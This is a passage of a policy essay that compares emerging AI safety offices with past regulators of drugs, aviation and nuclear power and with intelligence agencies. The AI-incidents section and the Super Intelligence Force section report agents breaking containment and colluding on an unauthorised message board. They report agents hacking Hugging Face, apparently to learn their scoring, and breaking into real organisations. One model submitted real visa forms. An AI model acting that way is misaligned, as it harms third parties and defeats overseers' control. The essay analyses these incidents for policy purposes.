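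| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | 8 months | 59 |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | More than 10,000 birth defects worldwide | 11 months | 83 |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | No single accident | | | 12 |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Crashes in 1931 and 1935 | 8 deaths and 5 deaths | 7 years and 3 years | 24 |
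| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | 26 months | 44 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | None | | | 3 years before |
| NRC opens, 1975 | No single accident | | | 18 |
| NRC reforms, from 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths | Began within a year | 22 |

Regulation took 83 years to mature for medicines, 44 for aviation and 18 for nuclear power, if maturity dates from the 1962 amendments, the 1958 Act and the opening of the NRC respectively. Aviation regulators could refuse permission much sooner, after 12 years, and nuclear regulators could do so before there was a commercial industry. By the end of 2026, frontier AI had been on general sale for about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT. Medicines and aviation also had no federal licensing law at that age, but nuclear power did.

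These figures are weak evidence that each new industry gets a mature regulator faster than the last. There are only three cases, and the 83-year figure for medicines depends on a fairly arbitrary starting date.

### Do accidents produce regulators?

Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. The Elixir Sulfanilamide case fits this narrative very well.

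People usually trace a famous law back to the accident that preceded it. They should also start with accidents and count how many led to a law. Kennedy cites an FAA report on midair collisions in the United States between 1938 and 1960. Of the 32 that involved a passenger plane, 22 were fatal, killing 456 people. The FAA's accounts of the 1958 Act's origins mention only three collisions.

Other accidents also changed little, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much changes after an accident. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people for years before 1937, and the head of the FDA complained that it still was. In January 1961 an experimental army reactor called SL-1 killed three technicians in Idaho, but Congress did not overhaul nuclear regulation. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and led to far greater changes.

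Accidents seem to matter most when officials already have a bill ready. The bill that became the 1938 drug Act had been before Congress for years when Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale, and Kefauver had been working on his for about three years when thalidomide became a scandal. Both disasters also changed the content of the law. Ballentine notes that Congress added the 1938 Act's section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy.

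Regulation can also come before an accident, as it did for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists called for a pause in experiments because they worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab. The NIH could withhold money from researchers who broke the rules. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills but passed none.

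No disaster followed, though this does not prove that the guidelines prevented one. Biologists gradually concluded that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. The episode shows that scientists and officials can agree on restrictions even when no one has died. Their job was easier than that of AI regulators would be, because the NIH funded much of the research and few companies had money at stake.

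Some early laws may have had causes other than the desire to protect the public. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* treats public protection as one of three explanations for the growth of federal regulation around 1906. Airlines in the 1920s wanted safety rules partly to attract customers. For forecasts of AI regulation, the support of AI companies may therefore matter as much as the next accident.

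### Offshore drilling

A regulator can also get worse with age. The Minerals Management Service, which the US Department of the Interior set up in 1982, regulated the safety of offshore oil drilling and collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it oversaw. On 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil leaked for 87 days.

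*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, found that the Minerals Management Service had fallen behind the industry it regulated. The agency's budget hit its lowest point in 1996, as deepwater drilling was expanding. By 2010 it had roughly 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Hours before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was not sealed. The agency's rules did not require that test or explain how to do it. In 1991 officials had begun considering a rule on how companies should manage safety, but they did not make one compulsory until after the disaster.

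The Interior Department broke up the MMS and separated safety regulation from revenue collection. Congress had done much the same with the AEC in 1974. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, but the United States kept safety and revenue in one agency for another two decades.

CAISI could face a similar conflict because it is part of the Department of Commerce, whose main mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it out of the department.

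### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

The NRC's critics accuse it of the opposite failing, stifling nuclear power. Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, made this charge in a June 2026 reply to Representative Ro Khanna. If he is right, copying the NRC could stifle AI, just as Libby feared regulation would stifle reactors.

The NRC's record gives its critics plenty of evidence. The agency received no full application for a new power plant between 1979 and 2007. According to President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors it has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Rule changes after Three Mile Island forced builders to redo work on plants already under construction. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more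 than $500 million preparing an application to certify one design.

But American utilities had lost interest in reactors before the NRC could have done much to discourage them. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and only 4 in 1975, the agency's first year, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The AEC had tightened its rules by then, which may also explain some of the fall.

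The years after 2007 are a better test, because companies did apply. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and the companies finished two. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, blames fracking, the financial crisis and the Fukushima accident for the failed revival, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance*. He has an interest in that explanation, but it is hard to see how the NRC could have stopped companies from building reactors it had already licensed, except by making them more expensive.

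The evidence supports a weaker version of Scholl's charge, that strict and changing rules raised the cost of nuclear power while economic conditions also did much to hold it back. This still matters because people may have died when companies built coal plants instead of reactors. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. A strict AI regulator could likewise delay a medical discovery, and nobody could identify the people it might have saved.

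Reforming an old regulator is also risky. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could undermine its independence and the public's confidence, which they think nuclear power needs in order to grow. E&E News's *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* cites three people who said that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency told the agency's leaders to expect to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors that the energy or defence departments had tested. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Castor (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, calls the dismissal illegal and the first of its kind at the NRC. Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Congress that the agency is not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *'Not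 under attack': NRC chair dismisses claims of Trump interference*).

### The AI incidents of 2026

Charlie Bullock, who predicted that interest in CAISI would surge after a frightening event, also told Transformer that policy tends to change in short bursts between long lulls. His prediction had an early test the same month, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

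*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) examined the agents' records. OpenAI was supposed to have kept about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

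On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

The government did not respond with a law. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. President Trump and six companies then signed their voluntary accord. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several developers, but Axios reported that that inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Someone who knew only the order of the news would probably have thought the accident prompted the inquiry.

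By early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack. Congress took eight months to pass a law after Elixir Sulfanilamide and 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, so its inaction by then is weak evidence of what it will eventually do. Several conditions that helped the older laws pass are also in place. Members of Congress have bills ready, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, much as the airlines had asked for regulation in the 1920s. But the victims so far are organisations and their computer systems, which are harder to sympathise with than the children who died from taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. President Trump has also opposed binding rules.

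### When the first accident cannot be undone

After the first deaths in 1937, the FDA could still find the bottles. The six gallons that people drank killed more than 100 of them. At that rate, the other 234 gallons would have killed about 4,000 more. Learning from accidents worked for medicines because the harm was limited, investigators could identify the cause, and there was time to prevent most of the harm.

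Some AI accidents might not leave time to pass a law afterward. No one can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, or an engineered virus once it is spreading. If the first serious accident is a pandemic or an AI system that permanently escapes human control, a law passed eight months later would be too late. A government that waits for an AI equivalent of Elixir Sulfanilamide therefore assumes that the first disaster will be small.

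One reply is that regulators can learn from near misses. The United States rewrote its drug laws in 1962 after a disaster that happened mostly in other countries, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed no one, showed that supposedly isolated agents can cooperate. But people have to pass the lesson on. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants. The warning did not reach Three Mile Island, where a valve of the same type stuck open 18 months later and the operators made the same mistake.

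Some dangers also produce few visible near misses for regulators to learn from. Failed hacking attempts are detected every day, but someone who tries and fails to make a pathogen with a model's help may leave no trace. The case for acting before an accident is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.

Rules written in advance can aim at the wrong danger, as the AEC's early focus on large broken pipes did. They can also be too strict, and the loss may be permanent for the people who needed the benefits. But a government can often correct excessive caution, as the NIH did when it relaxed its recombinant DNA rules two years after issuing them. That was easier because the rules were guidelines, not a statute, so the NIH could revise them as biologists learned more. Congress could similarly require AI safeguards against a few irreversible harms and let the regulator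 loosen them as evidence came in.

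## Regulators in their first years as the comparison

People who think it unfair to compare CAISI with agencies that have had decades to grow could instead make an age-matched comparison, which compares institutions at the same number of years after their founding. UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor both date from November 2023. The comparison at age three would be with the AEC's reactor licensing staff in 1957, the federal aviation inspectors of 1929 and the government chemists who tested food and drugs in 1909.

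Any new office has to recruit people, write procedures and learn the industry before it can do much. Kahneman got a useful answer about other curriculum teams because Fox compared teams at the same stage. All of these older bodies, including the AEC staff from which the NRC grew, would have looked badly inadequate in their third year compared with today's NRC.

When to start counting a regulator's age is less clear. Chemists at the Department of Agriculture had worked for 44 years before the 1906 law gave them something to enforce, and the AEC existed for years before private companies could own reactors. The ages below start from the law that gave each older body its regulatory job. UK AISI and CAISI have no such law, so their ages start from their founding.

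### Four regulators when they were young

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), an official history of early nuclear regulation, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission built a licensing organisation after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Harold Price, an agency lawyer, ran it. By the end of 1955 his division had 143 staff, of whom 58 worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mostly on radioactive isotopes. Price expected to need few technical people, just enough "to understand what the people outside are saying". The group that assessed reactor hazards had one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries when it joined his division. Within a year it had 14 professionals and five clerical staff.

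They had little to oversee. In 1957 utilities and manufacturers were planning or building about half a dozen power reactors. That August a small General Electric plant in California received the first operating licence for a privately owned reactor. When Price drafted the rules for licensing reactor operators in 1955, he told the commissioners that the rules would immediately affect only four people in the country.

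The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had strong legal powers but few standards to apply. Its general manager told Congress in 1957 that nearly every application raised new problems. The commission's *AEC Issues Effective Regulation on Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1957) announced binding limits that took effect in February of that year, 19 months after the AEC proposed them.

The Aeronautics Branch of the Department of Commerce moved faster. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, the branch hired its first inspector, Ralph Lockwood, on 6 December 1926. He tested his first aircraft the next day, although the government had no safety rules until 31 December. By the end of June 1927 the branch had hired 15 inspectors and hoped to have 50 a year later. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* reports that the branch had approved nine aircraft designs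 by then, and 170 by the middle of 1929.

The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Department of Commerce demand a full account of an aircraft's design, calculations and materials before registering it. But the department's Aeronautics Branch took no enforcement action until 22 March 1927, to give pilots time to learn the rules, and the FAA says the branch paid little attention to enforcement at first. Apart from its air traffic rules, the branch had no authority over flights within a single state.

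The Bureau of Chemistry had narrower powers. Under the *Pure Food & Drug Act* (1906), it examined samples to see whether companies had adulterated or mislabelled them. It then prepared cases for the courts, which decided whether anyone had broken the law. The FDA's *Early Work of the Bureau of Chemistry Drug Lab* lists four laboratories in the bureau's drug division. In an undated account, the bureau claims to have more than 300 scientists, engineers and inspectors and over $1.25 million a year. The account probably dates from the 1920s, so it describes the bureau more than a decade after the Act.

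Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a more recent case, began licensing fertility clinics and embryo research in August 1991. The government estimated its running costs for the first full year at £1.17 million, including £456,000 for staff and £158,000 for inspections (Hansard, 1991). The staff budget would cover about 20 employees, assuming each cost £23,000.

### Beside the AI bodies

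The budgets in this table are rough conversions to 2026 dollars, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Body | Age | Staff | Yearly budget | Legal power | What it oversaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC licensing division | 1 to 2 | 143, then 14 professionals reviewing reactors | — | Grant or refuse permits and licences | About half a dozen power reactors, plus research reactors and radioactive materials |
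| Aeronautics Branch | 1 | 15 inspectors | — | License pilots and aircraft | 9 approved designs, rising to 170 at age 3 |
| Bureau of Chemistry | Probably 14 or more | More than 300 | $20 million to $25 million | Test samples and prepare court cases | Makers of food and drugs |
| HFEA | 1 to 2 | Perhaps 20 | About $3.5 million | License and inspect | Fertility clinics and embryo research |
| UK AISI | 3 | More than three times CAISI's | Just under $90 million | None | Developers that cooperate |
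| CAISI | 3 | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About $15 million | None | Developers that cooperate |

If CAISI spent its whole budget on staff at $250,000 a person, it could employ 60 people and would have nothing left for computing power. That would be several times the number who reviewed reactors for the AEC in 1956, but less than half of Price's whole division. So CAISI's size looks ordinary for its age, while UK AISI looks large. Both look weak in legal power, because even the Bureau of Chemistry could take a company's product to court.

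The size comparison is shaky. None of the figures for the older regulators is for exactly age three, and there are no budget figures for the AEC's licensing division or the Aeronautics Branch. Money is also a poor measure across a century. Lockwood earned $5,000 a year, about $95,000 today, which is far less than a good AI engineer earns. He left in 1929 to become executive engineer at an aircraft manufacturer.

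### Age or workload?

A bigger problem is that an office's age may have little to do with how many people it needs. The AEC had 14 reviewers in 1956 because few companies wanted to build reactors. Four years later it had 15, which Mazuzan and Walker consider enough for the number of applications. The work was also slow, since several years usually passed between a reactor's construction permit and its operating licence.

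An office can be a normal size for its age and still be too small for its industry. Frontier AI was already a large industry when CAISI turned three. If the AEC's 14 reviewers had handled six projects in a year, the same ratio would require about 100 people for the 44 models that four companies released in 2026. This probably overstates the need, because the reviewers also dealt with research reactors and some of the 44 models were minor variants.

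The number of people at risk matters too. Almost nobody lived near a working private power reactor in 1957, so Price's staff could learn the job before their mistakes could hurt many people. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI models by the time the AI offices were three years old.

Early aviation is a closer match for the pace of AI development. The number of approved aircraft designs rose nearly twentyfold in two years, and the Aeronautics Branch relied on outsiders to keep up. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let it accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers, and its medical director appointed doctors across the country to examine pilots. The FAA still delegates much of this work, and it delegated some to Boeing employees when it certified the 737 MAX. An AI office that accepts developers' test results because it has too few testers could find the arrangement just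 as hard to give up later.

### Forerunners without legal power

UK AISI and CAISI may have more in common with the advisory and voluntary bodies that came before these regulators. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller, which could only give advice. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it. It then tried to think of a worse one, and if it could, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate. An engineer on the committee, who thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, resigned after the first meeting.

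The committee was influential because the government owned every reactor, so one agency could act on its advice. Once companies could apply to build their own reactors, the committee's part-time members could not keep up. A merged successor committee held seven full meetings in about a year, compared with twenty in the previous six years. The AEC also began hiring full-time reviewers.

British fertility doctors had a similar arrangement. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved embryo research but had no legal powers. The council had some influence over researchers because it funded much of their work, and doctors could see that Parliament was likely to legislate. The HFEA replaced the voluntary authority in 1991.

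CAISI has less leverage than either forerunner. It doesn't own the models or pay for the research, and developers have little reason to expect a strict federal law soon. The British government doesn't own the leading models either, but UK AISI has a larger staff, which gives developers more reason to want its help.

Congress passed a licensing law seven years after Teller's committee began, and the British voluntary body lasted six years. Those intervals are weak grounds for predicting binding AI rules around 2030, since both bodies are known today partly because a regulator followed them. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA also began without a law, and Congress never passed one.

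### Promoting and regulating

The AEC's early years are most useful as a warning about having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. Congress gave the AEC both jobs because so few people understood reactors that two agencies would have competed for the same experts. Two AI offices might compete for experts in the same way today.

In January 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered to waive its usual fuel charges for seven years for companies that would build reactors, to do research for them free in its laboratories and to pay for further research. A board of AEC staff ranked the proposals, partly by how much they would help nuclear power compete with other fuels. The commissioners in charge of this programme then decided whether the same reactors were safe enough to build. For some small utilities, the AEC also paid for the reactor and owned it.

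The wish to help the industry also affected the rules. Price's first draft of the rules on plutonium and enriched uranium would have required companies to keep double-entry accounts and measure every shipment. The commissioners thought these requirements too demanding, so the next draft left them out. Price argued that companies would guard the material because it was "more valuable than gold". Lewis Strauss, the chairman, replied that an enemy could steal enough for a weapon and would not care about American law. He gave way after Price promised inspections and the general manager warned against interfering with private business.

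Frontier developers have a similar commercial reason to protect their models from theft. Strauss's objection also applies to them, because if a thief uses a company's model to attack someone else, the company loses only the value of the model.

The AEC kept much of its safety work secret. Even the congressional committee that oversaw it did not routinely see what the staff and the safety advisers recommended. In 1957, after the dispute over Fermi 1, Congress required the advisers to publish a report on each power reactor and the AEC to hold a public hearing.

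Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion took another 18 years. In 1957 the AEC created a division that did only licensing and regulation, but its head still reported to the general manager, who also ran the programmes promoting nuclear power. In 1961 the commissioners made a new director of regulation answer directly to them. The general manager objected that this was premature and would duplicate staff. The commissioners acted partly because they feared Congress would impose something they liked less. Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, argued that year for two separate agencies, but President Kennedy disagreed, and Congress did not split the AEC until 1974.

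CAISI's position in the Department of Commerce raises the same worry. The Aeronautics Branch was also in that department and had to promote the industry it regulated. Its research unit was in the Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The department both investigated crashes and ran the radio beacons that guided aircraft. After the crash that killed Senator Cutting in 1935, it blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids.

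When Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An office with that job may hesitate to publish evidence that an American model is dangerous, because a foreign regulator could use it to justify new rules. UK AISI is also part of a department that promotes the technology it tests, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

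CAISI's conflict is milder than the AEC's in one respect. It neither subsidises nor licenses models, so its staff never have to rule on a project their own agency paid for. The greater risk is that its superiors will ignore or suppress its findings, as the administration did in June 2026 when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

The Bureau of Chemistry had this problem soon after 1906. Its head, Harvey Wiley, often clashed with the secretary of agriculture, James Wilson. In 1907 Wilson put a board in charge of enforcement policy, and in 1908 a panel of outside scientists began advising the department on the safety of food additives. Wiley's chemists kept testing samples but had less say over what the results meant. Moving CAISI to another department would not prevent this if the White House could still overrule it. A legal duty to publish its findings, like the one Congress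 imposed on the AEC's safety advisers, would protect it better.

### Early mistakes

Young regulators also made mistakes that had little to do with promoting their industries. In June 1959 the AEC licensed Coastwise Marine to collect low-level radioactive waste in Long Beach, California, and dump it at sea. Soon after the first deliveries, inspectors found that the company had no equipment for measuring radiation and no records of how radioactive its drums were. It later accepted drums above its legal limit, and the AEC revoked the licence in January 1961. The inspections caught the problems, but checking the company's equipment before it opened might have prevented them.

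A month after the AEC granted that licence, the US Public Health Service revealed that a Colorado uranium mill had contaminated the Animas River, a source of drinking water, far beyond permitted levels. Critics blamed the AEC for lax oversight of the mill. People downstream were lucky that a second agency, with no duty to promote nuclear power, was also measuring the water. Frontier AI has few such independent checks, because only developers and the testers they invite can closely examine an unreleased model.

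These failures make it less reassuring that CAISI looks normal for its age, since the AEC was also a normal young regulator at five years old and still licensed Coastwise Marine.

Early history also shows that the lines mature regulators enforce were not always clear. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where peaceful uses ended and dangerous ones began. She is replying to critics of the nuclear analogy, who say that nuclear technology has a clear line between the two and AI does not. Governments and engineers settled such lines through years of negotiation. Röhrlich also warns against treating history as a blueprint, since governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.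 AI may therefore lack standards partly because the field is young, though this does not mean that researchers will find them.

### How young regulators grow

The early figures suggest that regulators grow when they get new work. The AEC's reactor reviewers grew from 4 people to 19, including clerical staff, within a year of joining the licensing division. The professional staff then stayed about the same size for four years. The Aeronautics Branch hoped to more than triple its number of inspectors in its second year, after its rules had made inspections compulsory.

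If the same holds for AI, CAISI would grow quickly after Congress made testing compulsory and much more slowly without such a law. The evidence is thin and comes only from bodies that survived. Governments have also closed or severely underfunded young offices, and those offices rarely get an official history, so a forecast based on the AEC and the Aeronautics Branch is probably too optimistic. The White House's request for 2027 would be an exception, because it would nearly double CAISI's budget without giving it any power over developers.

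## Intelligence agencies as the comparison

CAISI and UK AISI have a lot in common with intelligence agencies, since they study a dangerous technology and brief officials but cannot give orders. In 2026 the American government increased the resemblance by classifying its main test for frontier models and putting the country's intelligence chief in charge of an AI task force.

### Collecting, analysing and warning

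Intelligence agencies collect information that people often want to hide, work out what it means, and warn someone who can act on it. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed western Cuba. Analysts recognised Soviet missiles in the pictures the next day, and President Kennedy heard about them on the morning of 16 October. Kennedy decided to respond with a naval blockade, and the analysts had no say in that decision.

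A regulator judges a company against rules that the company knows. An NRC inspector who finds a cracked pipe can compare it with a published standard, and the agency can order the operator to repair it or shut the plant down. The operator must let the inspector in but can contest the order.

Intelligence analysts can report a danger before anyone can calculate its probability. American agencies define words of probability as numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and they state separately how much they trust the evidence. An office could use this format to warn about AI-assisted bioterrorism long before anyone could draw a reliable event tree for it.

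Most of the differences between AI and the older hazardous industries also matter less when the comparison is with intelligence agencies. Intelligence analysts have spent decades watching a few secretive weapons programmes that didn't have to apply to them for a licence. They follow each programme continuously, so they don't have to finish one review before the next weapon appears. They are also used to technology with many uses, since a factory that makes vaccines could also make germ weapons.

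However, AI developers are less secretive than weapons laboratories. They publish long safety documents and invite outside testers in, so an AI office can learn a lot just by asking.

### Classified tests and unpublished reports

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme in June, gave the central decision to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own systems. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the order does not list it among those the director consults about a particular model.

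The order also lets the government help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to these models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it, although the order had not classified that part. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the White House did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say who had taken part. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

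CAISI also became more secretive, without gaining much influence inside the government. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Its staff kept testing, and seem to have examined Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, but their results apparently had little effect on that decision.

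Some of what CAISI used to publish was close to intelligence work. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI could not make DeepSeek fix this, so the report mainly served to warn people who might use the model. CAISI did not need spies to produce the report, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

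UK AISI has closer links with intelligence than CAISI had before 2026. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. UK AISI also partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These links have not stopped UK AISI from publishing research, and developers print some of its findings in their own safety documents. The National Cyber Security Centre also issues public warnings.

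### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. A few days earlier, he had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, is the Director of National Intelligence, so he heads the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's main adviser on their work. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI* (2026).

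The force's first duty is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It also has to write the report on risks and the government's role, due around February 2027, and, according to the remit quoted in Mint, "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will look at how companies report incidents and how the government could respond using its existing powers.

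The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary. All of them have other jobs, and the White House does not seem to have announced any staff or budget for the force.

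Its first test came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form but, when the copy failed to load, found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and that the department processed none of them. The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm.

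Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, and gave Michael the job of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It describes ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing, such as monitoring for unexpected activity and checking containment before restarting an agent.

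Clayton then told an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He said officials had instructed Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

By November the force was offering incentives. At a meeting on the 12th, officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to make companies more willing to report them. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from earlier threats of punishment. On 3 December the force met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed dates for hiring auditors and promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Officials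 also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

That assessment is ordinary intelligence work, but instructing companies and setting deadlines are closer to regulation. The force does both without a law authorizing it. Its influence over developers comes from the president and from agencies such as the FTC, so it could disappear if the White House changed its mind.

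President Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a secret memorandum, and Congress did not pass the main law governing electronic surveillance for intelligence until 1978. Someone using intelligence agencies as the comparison would therefore expect government involvement in AI to grow quickly by presidential order, with legal limits following much later.

### American companies are harder to watch

The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it police and subpoena powers. Intelligence agencies may spy on foreign organisations, but they face much stricter limits on collecting information about Americans, including American companies. The NSA can try to break into the computers of a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it normally needs OpenAI's consent or some form of legal process to see inside the company.

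Most leading frontier developers are American, and the intelligence model gives the US government less access to them than bank supervisors have to banks. It gives the government more access to Chinese developers than supervision would, because American regulators cannot inspect them.

### Secret standards

A government has good reason to classify a test of hacking ability. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that publishing the test would help adversaries learn which attacks the government can and can't detect. Developers might also train their models to pass a published test.

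But a company cannot build to a standard it has never seen. Axios reports that the government shares its threshold with developers only "as appropriate", and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the scheme covered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the August briefing would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Small developers are the most likely to be in that position.

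Mature regulators keep secrets too. The NRC does not publish the full details of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to repel, but it shares those details with the plants, which can then hire guards and build barriers to match. An AI office could likewise keep its test questions secret while still telling every developer what ability it was testing for, what score would trigger extra safeguards and how to challenge a result.

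The NRC is a weaker precedent for secrecy from the public, because it publishes its other safety standards. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith" alone. An agency could answer some of these objections by publishing which models it had tested, for how long and for which hazards, since this would give attackers little help.

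### Abuse and error

The history of American intelligence shows how secret cooperation between companies and the government can go wrong. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States, without court approval. By the end, NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month to read. A Senate committee under Frank Church exposed the programme in 1975 during a wider investigation, which also found that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and had sent him secret recordings with a note that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

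The telegraph programme began as a search for foreign secrets, and the NSA later searched the telegrams for the names of American protesters. An AI office might ask developers for records of conversations to find people planning attacks. Those records would also contain the medical worries, political opinions and confessions of millions of other users. In response to the Church Committee's findings, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and a special court to approve surveillance. An AI office with access to users' conversations would need similar checks.

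The NSA also has a conflict of interest. A software flaw endangers everyone who uses the software, but it also lets the NSA spy on its targets. The agency reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company in 2017, after someone had stolen its tools. Criminals and hostile governments could soon use the same method, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. If the NSA learned that a new model was unusually good at finding such flaws, it would have a reason to keep the model available for its own use.

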